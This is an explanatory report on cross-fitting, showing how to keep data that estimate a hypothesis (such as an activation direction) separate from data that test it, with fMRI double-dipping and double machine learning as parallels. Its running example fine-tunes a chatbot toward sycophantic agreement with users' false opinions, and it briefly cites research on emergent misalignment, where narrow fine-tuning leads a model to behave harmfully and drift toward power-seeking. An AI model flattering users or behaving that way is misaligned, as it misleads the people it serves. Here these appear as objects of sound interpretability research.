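# Cross-fitting in machine-learning experiments: keeping the data that define a hypothesis apart from the data that test it

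## What is cross-fitting, and what are the three jobs that data can do?

Cross-fitting makes fuller use of a limited set of examples without testing any hypothesis on the examples used to form it. The experimenter divides the examples into parts, gives each part one job and runs the experiment, then swaps the jobs and repeats until every part has done every job. Statisticians developed the method to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face a similar problem, because many of their experiments estimate some structure from examples and then need more examples to test whether it matters.

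Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chatbot learns to flatter users. She has 300 prompts in which a user states a mistaken opinion and asks whether it is right. Each prompt comes with two written replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects him. She uses some of the prompts to estimate a direction, roughly an arrow in the model's internal space that points from correcting towards agreeing. She then trains the model a little further on other prompts, with the agreeing replies as the target. She uses the rest to test whether the model became most inclined to agree where training pushed its internal state furthest along the arrow. If the correlation across prompts is high, she may be able to claim that her direction predicts what the training did, depending on which prompts she used for each step.

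### Activations, directions and gradients

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The fixed numbers in the calculation, often billions of them, are the model's parameters, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called an activation, for every token of the input. Activations change with the prompt. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which an activation is 3,584 or 4,096 numbers long.

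A direction is another list of the same length. The common recipe is to average the activations for one kind of text, average them for the opposite kind, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ would be the average activation over the agreeing replies and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ the average over the correcting ones. Nghiem and colleagues use this formula for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, with 150 activations on each side. It also works with only fifty labelled examples in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a study of how to pick the right answer from a list of candidates.

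The dot product, $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d}$, measures how far an activation lies along a direction. It is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the two averages differed by (3, 4), the difference would have length 5 and the direction would be (0.6, 0.8). If training then shifted an activation by (1, 2), the shift along the direction would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The researcher with the 300 prompts computes one such number for each prompt in her test. She could also add the direction to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, and a direction used this way is called a steering vector.

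Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller body of examples. It relies on a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ is a list with one entry per trainable parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. A fine-tuning step in its simplest form moves all of them a little the other way:

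$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{new}} = \boldsymbol{\theta} - \eta\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ denotes the parameters and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. The optimisers in everyday use refine this formula but depend on data in the same way. Each step computes its gradient from a small batch of examples, so different examples would have produced slightly different parameters. The whole sequence of changes is called the update path. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change.

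Researchers can state a hypothesis about a model using a direction, a gradient, a curvature, a distance between activations, or a subspace (everything one can reach by combining several directions). This report calls these objects estimated geometry because researchers have to estimate them from data. For example, a researcher can only estimate the true flattery direction, if there is one, and another hundred prompts would have given her a different estimate.

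### The geometry set, the path set and the test set

The geometry set, G, consists of the examples she uses to compute the estimated geometry, which defines her exact hypothesis. Until she has run the model on G, she can claim only that some direction is associated with flattery, without being able to specify which one.

The path set, P, contains the examples that determine how the model moves. In her experiment, these are the prompts and agreeing replies in the fine-tuning batches, and she uses them to find out where the model went.

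She uses the test set, T, to check whether the effect she predicted occurred. For each prompt in T, she records the activation and the probability that the model assigns to the agreeing reply, both before and after fine-tuning.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) used almost exactly this layout in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* to test whether one can predict how much it matters which of two tasks a model trains on first. They computed gradients and curvatures on one sample, took the training steps in both orders on a second, and measured the resulting difference in loss on a third. Each of their five tasks supplied 60 examples for the gradients and curvatures, 60 for the training steps and 128 for measuring the loss.

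The three jobs also appear, more loosely arranged, in Nghiem and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves harmfully well beyond that task. They take their directions from the model before fine-tuning, using prompts written for the purpose. They then fine-tune on datasets such as bad medical advice, with 1,000 samples per run, and measure the drift along the directions on 115 neutral prompts. They score actual misbehaviour separately, from the model's replies to an existing set of evaluation questions. The examples in that design could not easily change jobs, since a piece of bad medical advice is not a neutral prompt. The 300 prompts in the running example can change jobs only because each comes with both replies.

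### How this differs from training, validation and test sets

Machine learning courses teach a different three-way split of data. A developer fits the parameters on a training set, compares settings such as the learning rate on a validation set, and reports a final score on a test set. This split tests how well the model will do on new data, whereas the flattery experiment tests the researcher's claim about the model. If her fine-tuning works, the model will agree with more false opinions than before. That makes it a worse model by any sensible measure, but her claim about the direction may still be right.

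P resembles a training set and T resembles a test set, but G has no counterpart in the ordinary train/test split, so an ordinary split is not enough. Suppose she fine-tunes on prompts 101 to 200 and keeps prompts 201 to 300 out of the training, but also computes her direction from prompts 201 to 300. A developer would call this clean because the model has never trained on a test prompt. But as a test of her claim it is circular, because she checks the hypothesis on the same prompts she used to form it.

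Counting the sets does not help either. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), which studies how models choose between two documents, uses three sets for each direction it reports. For one direction in a Qwen model, it used 235 rows to compute the direction, 54 validation rows to select it, and a separate test split for the final score. This design is sound for testing whether the model's choice can be read from a direction. But the model is not trained between the estimate and the final score, so the first two sets both belong to G, and there is no P.

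### Rotating the jobs

The simplest approach is sample splitting, in which the researcher shuffles her 300 prompts and divides them once, with 100 for G, 100 for P and 100 for T. This keeps the jobs apart, and sometimes it is all the budget allows. But her correlation then uses only 100 of the 300 prompts, and a different shuffle might have given her a noticeably different number.

Cross-fitting repeats the experiment with the jobs exchanged among the three parts of the data, called folds. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the original model.

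| Run | G: estimate the direction | P: fine-tune the model | T: measure the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prompts 1–100 | prompts 101–200 | prompts 201–300 |
| 2 | prompts 101–200 | prompts 201–300 | prompts 1–100 |
| 3 | prompts 201–300 | prompts 1–100 | prompts 101–200 |

After the third run, each prompt has been once in G, once in P and once in T, and never in two of them during the same run. She can average the three correlations, and all 300 prompts have been used in the test. She also has to do three fine-tuning runs instead of one, which is the main drawback with a large model.

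There are six ways to assign three jobs to three folds. The table uses the three cyclic ones, in which every job moves along by one fold from one run to the next. The other three are the same assignments with G and P swapped. She can run those too if she has the resources, but the first three are enough to use every prompt for every job.

Cross-fitting is often confused with cross-validation, which also rotates folds. In k-fold cross-validation, one divides the data into k folds, fits a model on all but one, scores it on the fold left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The average score is the end product, an estimate of how well models fitted this way predict new data. In cross-fitting, what was fitted without a fold is used in a further step of the analysis on that fold. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), a study of how to tell which language model wrote a sequence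 of integers, uses a version with two jobs. Its procedure trains two encoders (networks that turn a sequence into scores for the candidate models) on four folds and applies them to the fifth, repeating this for each of the five folds. Every training answer then has out-of-fold scores, meaning scores from encoders that never trained on it. These scores become the training data for a further module that combines the two encoders, whereas only averaging their accuracy would be cross-validation. The flattery direction is also out-of-fold, because in each run the researcher computes it without the prompts she then applies it to.

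The name "cross-fitting" comes from causal statistics. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) gave the name to swapping the roles of a main and an auxiliary sample and averaging the results. Names vary for versions with more than two sets. Peyrot and Petit (2026), in *crossfit*, found that related designs are called "double", "three-way", "triple" and "multiway" cross-fitting.

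Papers use these names inconsistently, so it helps to check how a study used its sets. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call their three-sample test cross-fitted, but as they describe it, each block of examples, including the one for geometry, keeps the same job throughout. By the definitions used here, that is sample splitting with three sets. It separates the jobs as well as rotating the blocks would, but each example does only one job.

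### When two sets are enough

An experiment needs a path set only if examples decide where the model goes, and many experiments have no such step. If the researcher asks only whether her direction separates agreeing replies from correcting ones in the untouched model, she needs only G and T. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) has this form. It fits a direction to separate true statements from false ones in small language models, using some folds for fitting and the others for scoring. Everything that the data could influence belongs on the fitting side, including the choice of layer, because the best of 29 layers will look good partly by luck. The two statements of a true–false pair always stay in the same fold because they share a topic.

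Two sets can also be enough when the model does move. Suppose the researcher adds her direction to the activations at a strength that she fixed beforehand. The move then depends on no data outside G, so T is the only other set she needs. If she instead tries several strengths on some prompts and keeps the one that works best, those prompts have helped shape the hypothesis and can't appear in T. The move can also be random. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko shift a model's parameters at random 256 times and test whether the gradient predicts the change in loss. The shifts use no examples, so two separate sets would have been enough, one for the gradient and one for the loss. They used the same 32 examples for both, so they describe the result as an in-sample check.

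Fine-tuning is different because quirks of P can also affect the result. If P overlaps with T, the model may have memorised replies to the test prompts. If P overlaps with G, the direction and the movement share whatever was peculiar about those prompts, and they can line up for that reason alone. A researcher has to keep all three sets apart if she wants her claim to hold for a direction estimated on one batch of prompts, a model trained on another and behaviour on a third.

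Sharing examples is sometimes appropriate. In another part of their study, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko calculate the effect of task order in two ways, once from curvature and once by taking the steps, and they deliberately use the same batches for both. They want to check whether the formula and the code are accurate, and different batches would add sampling noise to the comparison. They drew three samples to address the separate question of whether the formula predicts anything about other batches.

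## Why does reusing the same examples make a hypothesis look right?

Any set of examples has quirks. A hundred prompts may happen to include several about medicine, or a few whose wording makes the model unusually agreeable. A direction that the researcher computes from these prompts reflects their quirks along with whatever is true of flattery in general. Both help the direction predict results on the same prompts, but only the general part can help on new ones, so testing on the original prompts makes the direction look more predictive than it is.

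Reusing the same examples can mislead a researcher in two ways. She may try many hypotheses and keep the one that did best on those examples, which produces a selection effect. Or she may compare two estimates that contain the same noise, a mistake that even a careful researcher can make when testing a single hypothesis.

### Picking the best of 100 directions

Suppose the researcher has 100 candidate directions from different layers, and none of them has anything to do with flattery. She gives each one the same exam. It consists of 100 replies, half agreeing and half correcting, which she sorts into the two kinds by how far their activations lie along the direction. A useless direction does no better than a coin, so she should expect a score of 50%, with a standard error of

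$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points.

If she tried one direction, she would rarely see a score above 60%. But she tries 100 and keeps the best. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so her best direction should score about 50 + 2.5 × 5 = 62.5%. If she then computed a p-value as though she had tried only that direction, she would get about 0.006 and could easily believe she had found something. On 100 fresh replies, the same direction's expected score is 50%.

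These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the 100 scores are independent. Directions from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 100 real candidates would behave like a smaller number of independent ones. This would lower the best score only a little, because the maximum changes slowly with the number of candidates. With 29 candidates, the number of layers in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the best useless one would still score about 60%, and with 1,000 it would score about 66%. Testing each direction on more replies helps more. With 1,000 replies per direction, the standard error is 1.6 points and the best of 100 useless directions scores about 54%.

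She could also use a stricter threshold for significance. After the usual correction for 100 attempts, a score must reach about 66.5% to be significant at the 5% level, so the 62.5% would fail. But the correction only helps her decide whether there is any signal at all. If a direction passes with 68%, that score is probably still too high, because she picked the direction for its high score.

### When the same noise enters twice

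Now suppose she has one hypothesis and does no picking. She estimates the gradient from G and uses it to predict how far the loss will fall when she takes one fine-tuning step on P. Then she measures the fall on T. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the true gradient, the one she would get from an unlimited supply of prompts. Each set gives her the true gradient plus an error:

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}}_G = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{e}_G, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{g}}_P = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{e}_P, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{g}}_T = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{e}_T$$

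Each of these lists has $d$ entries. Assume that the errors have mean zero, are independent across entries and sets, and each have variance $s^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the set and $s^2$ is the variance for a single example.

The fine-tuning step moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}_P$. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the movement (this ignores curvature), so

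$$\text{predicted change} = -\eta\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}_G \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_P, \qquad \text{measured change} \approx -\eta\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}_T \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_P.$$

Both should come to $-\eta\,|\mathbf{g}|^2$ on average. Multiplying out the dot product in the prediction gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}}_G \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_P = |\mathbf{g}|^2 + \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{e}_P + \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{e}_G + \mathbf{e}_G\cdot\mathbf{e}_P.$$

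When G and P are separate, the last three terms average zero. In particular, $\mathbf{e}_G\cdot\mathbf{e}_P$ adds up $d$ products of unrelated errors, and the positive ones cancel the negative ones on average. (Statisticians who estimate treatment effects have to control a similar product of errors.)

**If G and P are the same**, the last term becomes $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{e}$, a sum of squares. Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels:

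$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\mathbf{g}}_G \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}_P\big] = |\mathbf{g}|^2 + \frac{d\,s^2}{n}$$

The predicted fall is too large by $\eta$ times the extra term. If she claims that training moves the model along her estimated gradient, the claim will look right even when the true gradient is zero, because the model moves along the noise she measured.

**If P and T are the same**, the measured change includes the same extra term. The loss on those prompts does fall by the measured amount, just as training loss usually falls further than test loss. She would be wrong to report this as the effect on prompts in general.

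**If G and T are the same**, then $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_G$ and $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_T$ are identical, so the prediction matches the measurement for every possible path, even if $\mathbf{g}$ is zero and there was nothing to predict. As long as P is separate, neither the prediction nor the measurement is inflated on average, so she has no oddly large result to make her suspicious. An ordinary train/test split does not rule out this overlap.

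Suppose $|\mathbf{g}|^2 = 1$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 1$, ignoring the step size, which multiplies everything equally. With 100 examples per set, the extra term is 10,000/100 = 100, so she gets 101 on average when the true value is 1. The spread around 101 is only about 1.4. If she repeated the circular experiment on new prompts, she would get roughly 101 again and might think the consistency made the result reliable.

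With separate sets, the estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,|\mathbf{g}|^2 s^2}{n} + \frac{d\,s^4}{n^2}} = \sqrt{0.02 + 1} \approx 1.$$

An estimate of 1, give or take 1, has the wrong sign about one time in six. Separating the sets hasn't given her a useful answer, but she can at least see from the spread that she needs more data.

She could also try many small steps in random directions and correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones. The correlation is exactly 1 if G and T are the same set, but about 0.01 if they are separate. With separate sets, each estimated gradient has a squared length of about 101, and the two gradients share only 1 of that. The table repeats the calculation with 10,000 examples per set. All of its figures are calculated from the assumptions above, not measured in an experiment.

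| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Separate sets: average estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Separate sets: standard deviation | about 1 | about 0.017 |
| G = P (prediction) or P = T (measurement): average | 101 | 2 |
| Correlation over random steps, G and T separate | about 0.01 | about 0.5 |
| Correlation over random steps, G = T | 1 | 1 |

With a hundred times more data, the estimate from separate sets is very good, but the estimate from a reused set is still twice the true value. She would need a million examples in each set to reduce the inflation to 1%. The perfect correlation from G = T remains however much data she collects.

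Real gradients have far more than 10,000 entries, and their errors are neither independent nor equal in size, so putting a model's parameter count into this formula won't reliably give the right answer. The squared errors still don't cancel, so experiments on the order of training tasks need separate samples too.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into both problems years earlier, in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood flow in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Researchers often pick out the voxels that seem to respond to something and then analyse those in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called using the same data for both steps "double dipping" when the selection can affect the result. They reviewed the 134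 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong in their main claims, since the circular result was not always the important one and they couldn't tell how large the distortions were.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues then showed how large the distortion can get. Volunteers in a scanner had looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tried to tell from the brain activity which category of object a person was seeing and which judgement the person was making. They first used all the scanning runs to select the voxels that differed significantly between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd runs and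 testing it on the even ones. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time on each question, where guessing would give 50%.

The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. Choosing the voxels without looking at the test runs reduced accuracy to chance, both on the random numbers and for the judgement in the real data. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant. So one finding was false and the other was true but exaggerated, and the circular analysis had made them look equally strong.

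The classifier in that example was trained and tested on separate runs, but the voxels had already been selected using all of them. The researcher with the 300 prompts would make the same error if she picked her layer using all the prompts and then rotated G, P and T. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend redoing the selection inside every fold, even though the selected voxels may then differ between folds. Her chosen layer could likewise differ between runs.

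A second demonstration, with simulated data, suggests that selection can bias a result even when the thing selected is real. The simulated brain had a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. Kriegeskorte and colleagues located it by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for multiple tests, and they found the right region. But noise determined which voxels at its edge were selected, and those whose measured response to A was too high by chance were more likely to be included. When they compared A with B inside the region, using the same data, 20 of 100 simulations showed a significant difference at the 5% level, although the true responses were equal.

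They also warn that selecting voxels by their total response to A and B can bias a later test of the difference between A and B, even though the sum and the difference look unrelated. If the experiment has fewer measurements of B, the average for B is noisier, so the selection favours voxels in which B came out high by luck. This biases the difference towards B. The same bias could arise if someone chose a layer for its strong overall response and then compared two groups of prompts of unequal size.

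People sometimes double dip without searching for anything. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that compares neurons' firing before and after a manipulation and finds no overall change. The researchers then divide the neurons by how active they were at the start. The neurons that began low appear to rise, because some of them were low only by chance and are closer to the average when measured again. A researcher who sorts prompts by how often the model agreed before fine-tuning, judging from a few sampled replies each, can expect the same apparent rise among the prompts that started lowest. To avoid it, she could sort the prompts using one batch of replies and use a separate batch as the baseline for measuring change.

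The crudest form of the error is to train a classifier and score it on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no example in their field, but they explain that in a space with 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate 100 points perfectly, even when the points all come from one distribution. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a classifier with one adjustable weight for each could probably separate the agreeing replies in G from the correcting ones even with shuffled labels.

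Statisticians now avoid reusing examples when they use one classifier to check another. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, test whether a classifier's stated probabilities are accurate. They draw artificial labels from those probabilities and train a second classifier, called a distinguisher, to tell the artificial labels from the real ones. If it can't, it should score about 0.5, and the first classifier is doing well. A flexible distinguisher could score above 0.5 on its training data by memorising the examples, so they train it on one part of the data and score it on another. They then cross-fit so that splitting doesn't reduce the sample size.

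### Correlations that were too high

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, another paper from 2009, caused a bigger stir. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) had noticed that studies were reporting remarkably strong correlations between brain activity and personality. One study found a correlation of .96 between proneness to anxiety and the response to angry speech. Another, with 13 people, found a correlation of .88 between distress at being excluded from a game and activity in one brain region.

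They doubted these numbers because noise in two measures weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B},$$

where reliability is roughly how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. They put the reliability of personality scales at no more than about .8 and of fMRI at about .7. Even if the true correlation were perfect, one should then expect to observe no more than about .74. (The formula also explains the 0.01 in the gradient example. Each gradient estimate there is one part signal to 100 parts noise, so its reliability is 1/101, and the expected correlation is 1/101 as well.)

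Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had computed the correlations in 55 articles and got answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. To show the effect of this procedure, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments using pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. The reported correlations were very high, and the scatterplots looked convincing.

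They made the same point with the stock market. They compared ten days of temperature readings from an island in Alaska with 3,315 securities traded in New York and kept the securities that were most strongly correlated with the temperatures. The average correlation among those securities was −.87.

The same selection can also produce a false contrast. One study in the survey reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (.88) but not in women (−.03), while another region showed the reverse (.88 in women, −.07 in men). The researchers had chosen the insula voxel because it correlated with jealousy in men, and the other voxel because it correlated with jealousy in women, so only the high correlations had gone through selection. An experimenter makes the same mistake if she picks the layer where a direction works best in a fine-tuned model and then shows that it does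 nothing in a control model. The control is informative only if she picks the layer using other data.

The critics mostly accepted the statistics but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended searching the whole brain as a valid one-step way to find regions with a reliable correlation. They said the published correlation only described what the search had found. They also argued that the inflation was modest, about .12 on average, and that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations at typical sample sizes.

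In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation isn't zero. But they found that researchers had treated the resulting correlations as measures of strength. One group had compared a correlation of this kind with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait, while a questionnaire explained 16%. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis that used independent data to measure the inflation. In it, Poldrack and Mumford found that a correlation of about .81 fell to about .56, which reduces the share of variation explained from about 66% to 31%. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that one case can't settle how large the inflation usually was.

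Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. According to its abstract, the inflation may be even worse than the original paper suggested. With 10 people, a correlation has to reach about .72 to pass a one-sided test at the 1% level, so every voxel that passes has a correlation of at least .72, whatever the true correlation is. With 100 people, the threshold is about .23. I don't think this excuses reuse, since even a tiny study would give an unbiased estimate if researchers measured the effect on fresh data and reported it whatever it was.

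Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition”*, pointed out that this was a form of selection bias, neither new nor peculiar to fMRI. To avoid it, Vul and colleagues suggested choosing voxels without looking at the personality scores, or using half the scanning runs to choose the voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. Related problems persist in the field. Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, revisited a study of personality and brain connectivity and extended its statistical methods to illustrate the effect of testing many things at once.

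### Measuring the distance between two patterns

Neuroscientists have also worked out how to handle noise that is multiplied by itself, a problem they meet when measuring how different the brain's responses to two stimuli are. They often average the activity pattern for each stimulus and compute the distance between the averages. Even if the true patterns are identical, noise makes the two averages differ a little, so the distance comes out above zero. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) traces this to the squaring of the noise, which also happens when G = P.

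The same thing would happen to the flattery researcher if she measured how far apart agreeing and correcting replies lie inside the model. Suppose she has 100 of each, and an activation has 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1 between replies. Even if the two kinds of reply did not differ, the squared distance between their mean activations would average 4,096 × 2/100, or about 82.

A cross-validated distance avoids this. She divides the prompts into halves A and B, computes the difference between the two averages in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences:

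$$\tilde{D} = \big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}_A - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}_A\big)\cdot\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}_B - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}_B\big)$$

The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the products of the two average to zero and the expected value is the true squared distance. In her case that is 0 instead of 82. Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, compared several measures on simulations and four fMRI datasets and recommended a cross-validated distance, partly because it has a meaningful zero point. The estimate can be negative, even though a true squared distance cannot, because when the true distance is zero the estimates have to fall evenly on both sides of it, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) notes.

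Dividing the data into $M$ parts and multiplying only different parts also raises the variance. When the true distance is zero, the variance rises by a factor of $M/(M-1)$, as Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) derived in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. Two halves double it, while ten parts raise it by only 11%. For the researcher's two halves, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 instead of 1.8, which is a small increase compared with the error of 82 that the method removes.

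The upward bias often differs from one distance to another, so it can mislead her even if she only wants to know which distances are larger. A condition with fewer measurements has a noisier average and so appears further from the other conditions. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no true differences between them but a slight correlation (.15) in the noise of neighbouring ones. They then tested which of two theories about the conditions fitted better. Ordinary distances favoured the same theory in 76.8% of simulations, although both were equally wrong. With cross-validated distances, each theory fitted better half the time.

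Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, explain the formula more intuitively. The cross-validated distance equals the average distance between different conditions across the two halves, minus the average distance between each condition and itself across the halves. This subtraction removes the distance that noise alone would create. They also show that, if the data were split at random, adding the distances between different conditions within the same half makes the estimate slightly less variable.

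Splitting does not repair correlations or cosine similarities (the dot product of two lists after scaling each to length one) in the same way. Noise pulls them towards zero, and Caplette and Lippé note that one cannot remove this bias completely without modelling it. They recommend averaging the data before computing the correlation, because averaging many noisy correlations reduces the scatter but not the bias. In the gradient example, the two sets have exactly the same true gradient, so the true cosine is 1. If the researcher had 100 pairs of batches with 100 examples in each batch, averaging the 100 cosines would give about 0.01, while pooling the batches on each side before computing the cosine would give about 0.5.

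## What does statistical theory promise when the data are split?

Splitting the data provides a fairly modest guarantee. It relies on the fact that the prompts in T had no influence on the direction the researcher computed from G, so she can treat that direction as a fixed list of numbers when she tests it on T.

Write $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ for her direction and $s(Z, \mathbf{d})$ for the score that a direction $\mathbf{d}$ gets on a test example $Z$, for instance 1 if it puts a reply on the correct side and 0 if not. Suppose the $n$ examples in T are independent of G and come from the population she cares about. Then

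$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in T} s(Z_i, \hat{\mathbf{d}}) \;\Big|\; G\right] = R(\hat{\mathbf{d}}),$$

where the bar means "given G" and $R(\hat{\mathbf{d}})$ is the average score that this direction would get on an unlimited supply of new examples. If the direction sorts 70 of 100 test replies correctly, then 70% is an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 points. She may have found the direction by trying a hundred candidates or by training an elaborate classifier, and the guarantee holds either way, provided she did all of it inside G. (A correlation is not a simple average, so in small samples it can be slightly biased, but the usual methods for correlations still apply.)

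The guarantee covers the measured accuracy of $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$, not whether it is the true flattery direction. If most of her agreeing replies are shorter than the correcting ones, a direction that tracks length might sort 90% of the held-out replies correctly. The 90% figure would be accurate, but she would be wrong to call that direction flattery.

It doesn't require her to keep G and P apart either. Given both sets, the direction and the fine-tuned model are fixed, so the average over T is an unbiased estimate of what that model does along that direction, even if she made both from the same prompts. But the direction and the model would then share quirks of those prompts, which a separate T can't remove, so she can't use T to learn whether a direction from one batch predicts the effect of training on another.

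Chernozhukov and colleagues trace statisticians' use of the guarantee to work in the 1980s on semiparametric problems, in which one wants a few numbers but must also estimate a function of unknown shape. In 1982, Bickel used a small fraction of the sample to estimate the unknown function, and in 1986, Schick used two equal halves.

Athey and Imbens applied the idea to decision trees in 2016. A tree sorts people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, and an analyst can then estimate how much a treatment helps each group. If she picks the questions that make the effects look most different across groups and estimates the effects from the same people, the largest estimates will tend to be too large. To build an "honest" tree, she picks the questions using one sample and estimates the effects using another.

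### Double machine learning

In many problems the fitted object is not itself the hypothesis. It is a nuisance function, something the analyst has to estimate on the way to the number she wants. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, use the example of MTurk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Economists wanted to know how much faster workers take up a job when it pays more. They used the model

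$$Y = \theta D + m(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the logarithm of the time until someone takes the job, $D$ is the logarithm of the pay, and $X$ describes the job, including its text. They wanted $\theta$. The function $m$ is a nuisance, but they couldn't ignore it, since tedious jobs may both pay more and take longer to fill.

Double machine learning estimates $\theta$ in four steps:

1. Divide the jobs at random into folds, say five.
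2. For each fold, use the other four to train one model that predicts $Y$ from $X$ and another that predicts $D$ from $X$. Call their predictions $\hat{\ell}(X)$ and $\hat{r}(X)$.
3. On the fold left out, compute the residuals $\tilde{Y} = Y - \hat{\ell}(X)$ and $\tilde{D} = D - \hat{r}(X)$.
4. Pool the residuals from all five folds and regress one on the other:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{D}_i \tilde{Y}_i}{\sum_i \tilde{D}_i^2}$$

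This works because subtracting averages removes $m(X)$. Let $\ell(X)$ and $r(X)$ be the true averages of $Y$ and $D$ among jobs with the same $X$. Averaging the model over such jobs gives $\ell(X) = \theta r(X) + m(X)$, and subtracting this from the model leaves $Y - \ell(X) = \theta\,(D - r(X)) + \varepsilon$. The regression tests whether jobs that pay more than similar jobs also fill faster than similar jobs.

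Now suppose the analyst trains both models on all the jobs instead of using folds. A flexible model partly memorises each outcome it trains on, so its prediction for a job depends on that job's own random error. Statisticians call the result own-observation bias, and Chernozhukov and colleagues give an artificial example in which even an excellent model causes it. In a slightly adapted version, $\hat{r}$ is perfect, and so is $\hat{\ell}$ except that on its training data it moves each prediction a fraction $1/N^{0.4}$ of the way towards the observed outcome, where $N$ is the sample size. Every $\tilde{Y}$ then shrinks by that fraction, and so does $\hat{\theta}$.

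With 10,000 jobs, the fraction is 2.5%. If $\theta$ is 1 and both residuals have a variance of 1, the standard error is 1%, so the bias is 2.5 standard errors and a 95% confidence interval contains the truth only about 29% of the time. With a million jobs, the bias falls to 0.4%, but the standard error falls faster, to 0.1%, so the interval contains the truth only about 2% of the time.

### Why small errors in the predictions do little harm

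Cross-fitting removes own-observation bias, but the predictions will still be wrong on new data. Machine learning methods usually smooth their predictions to make them less noisy, which introduces a systematic error known as regularisation bias. Splitting the data doesn't remove this error, and the residual-on-residual formula is designed to account for it.

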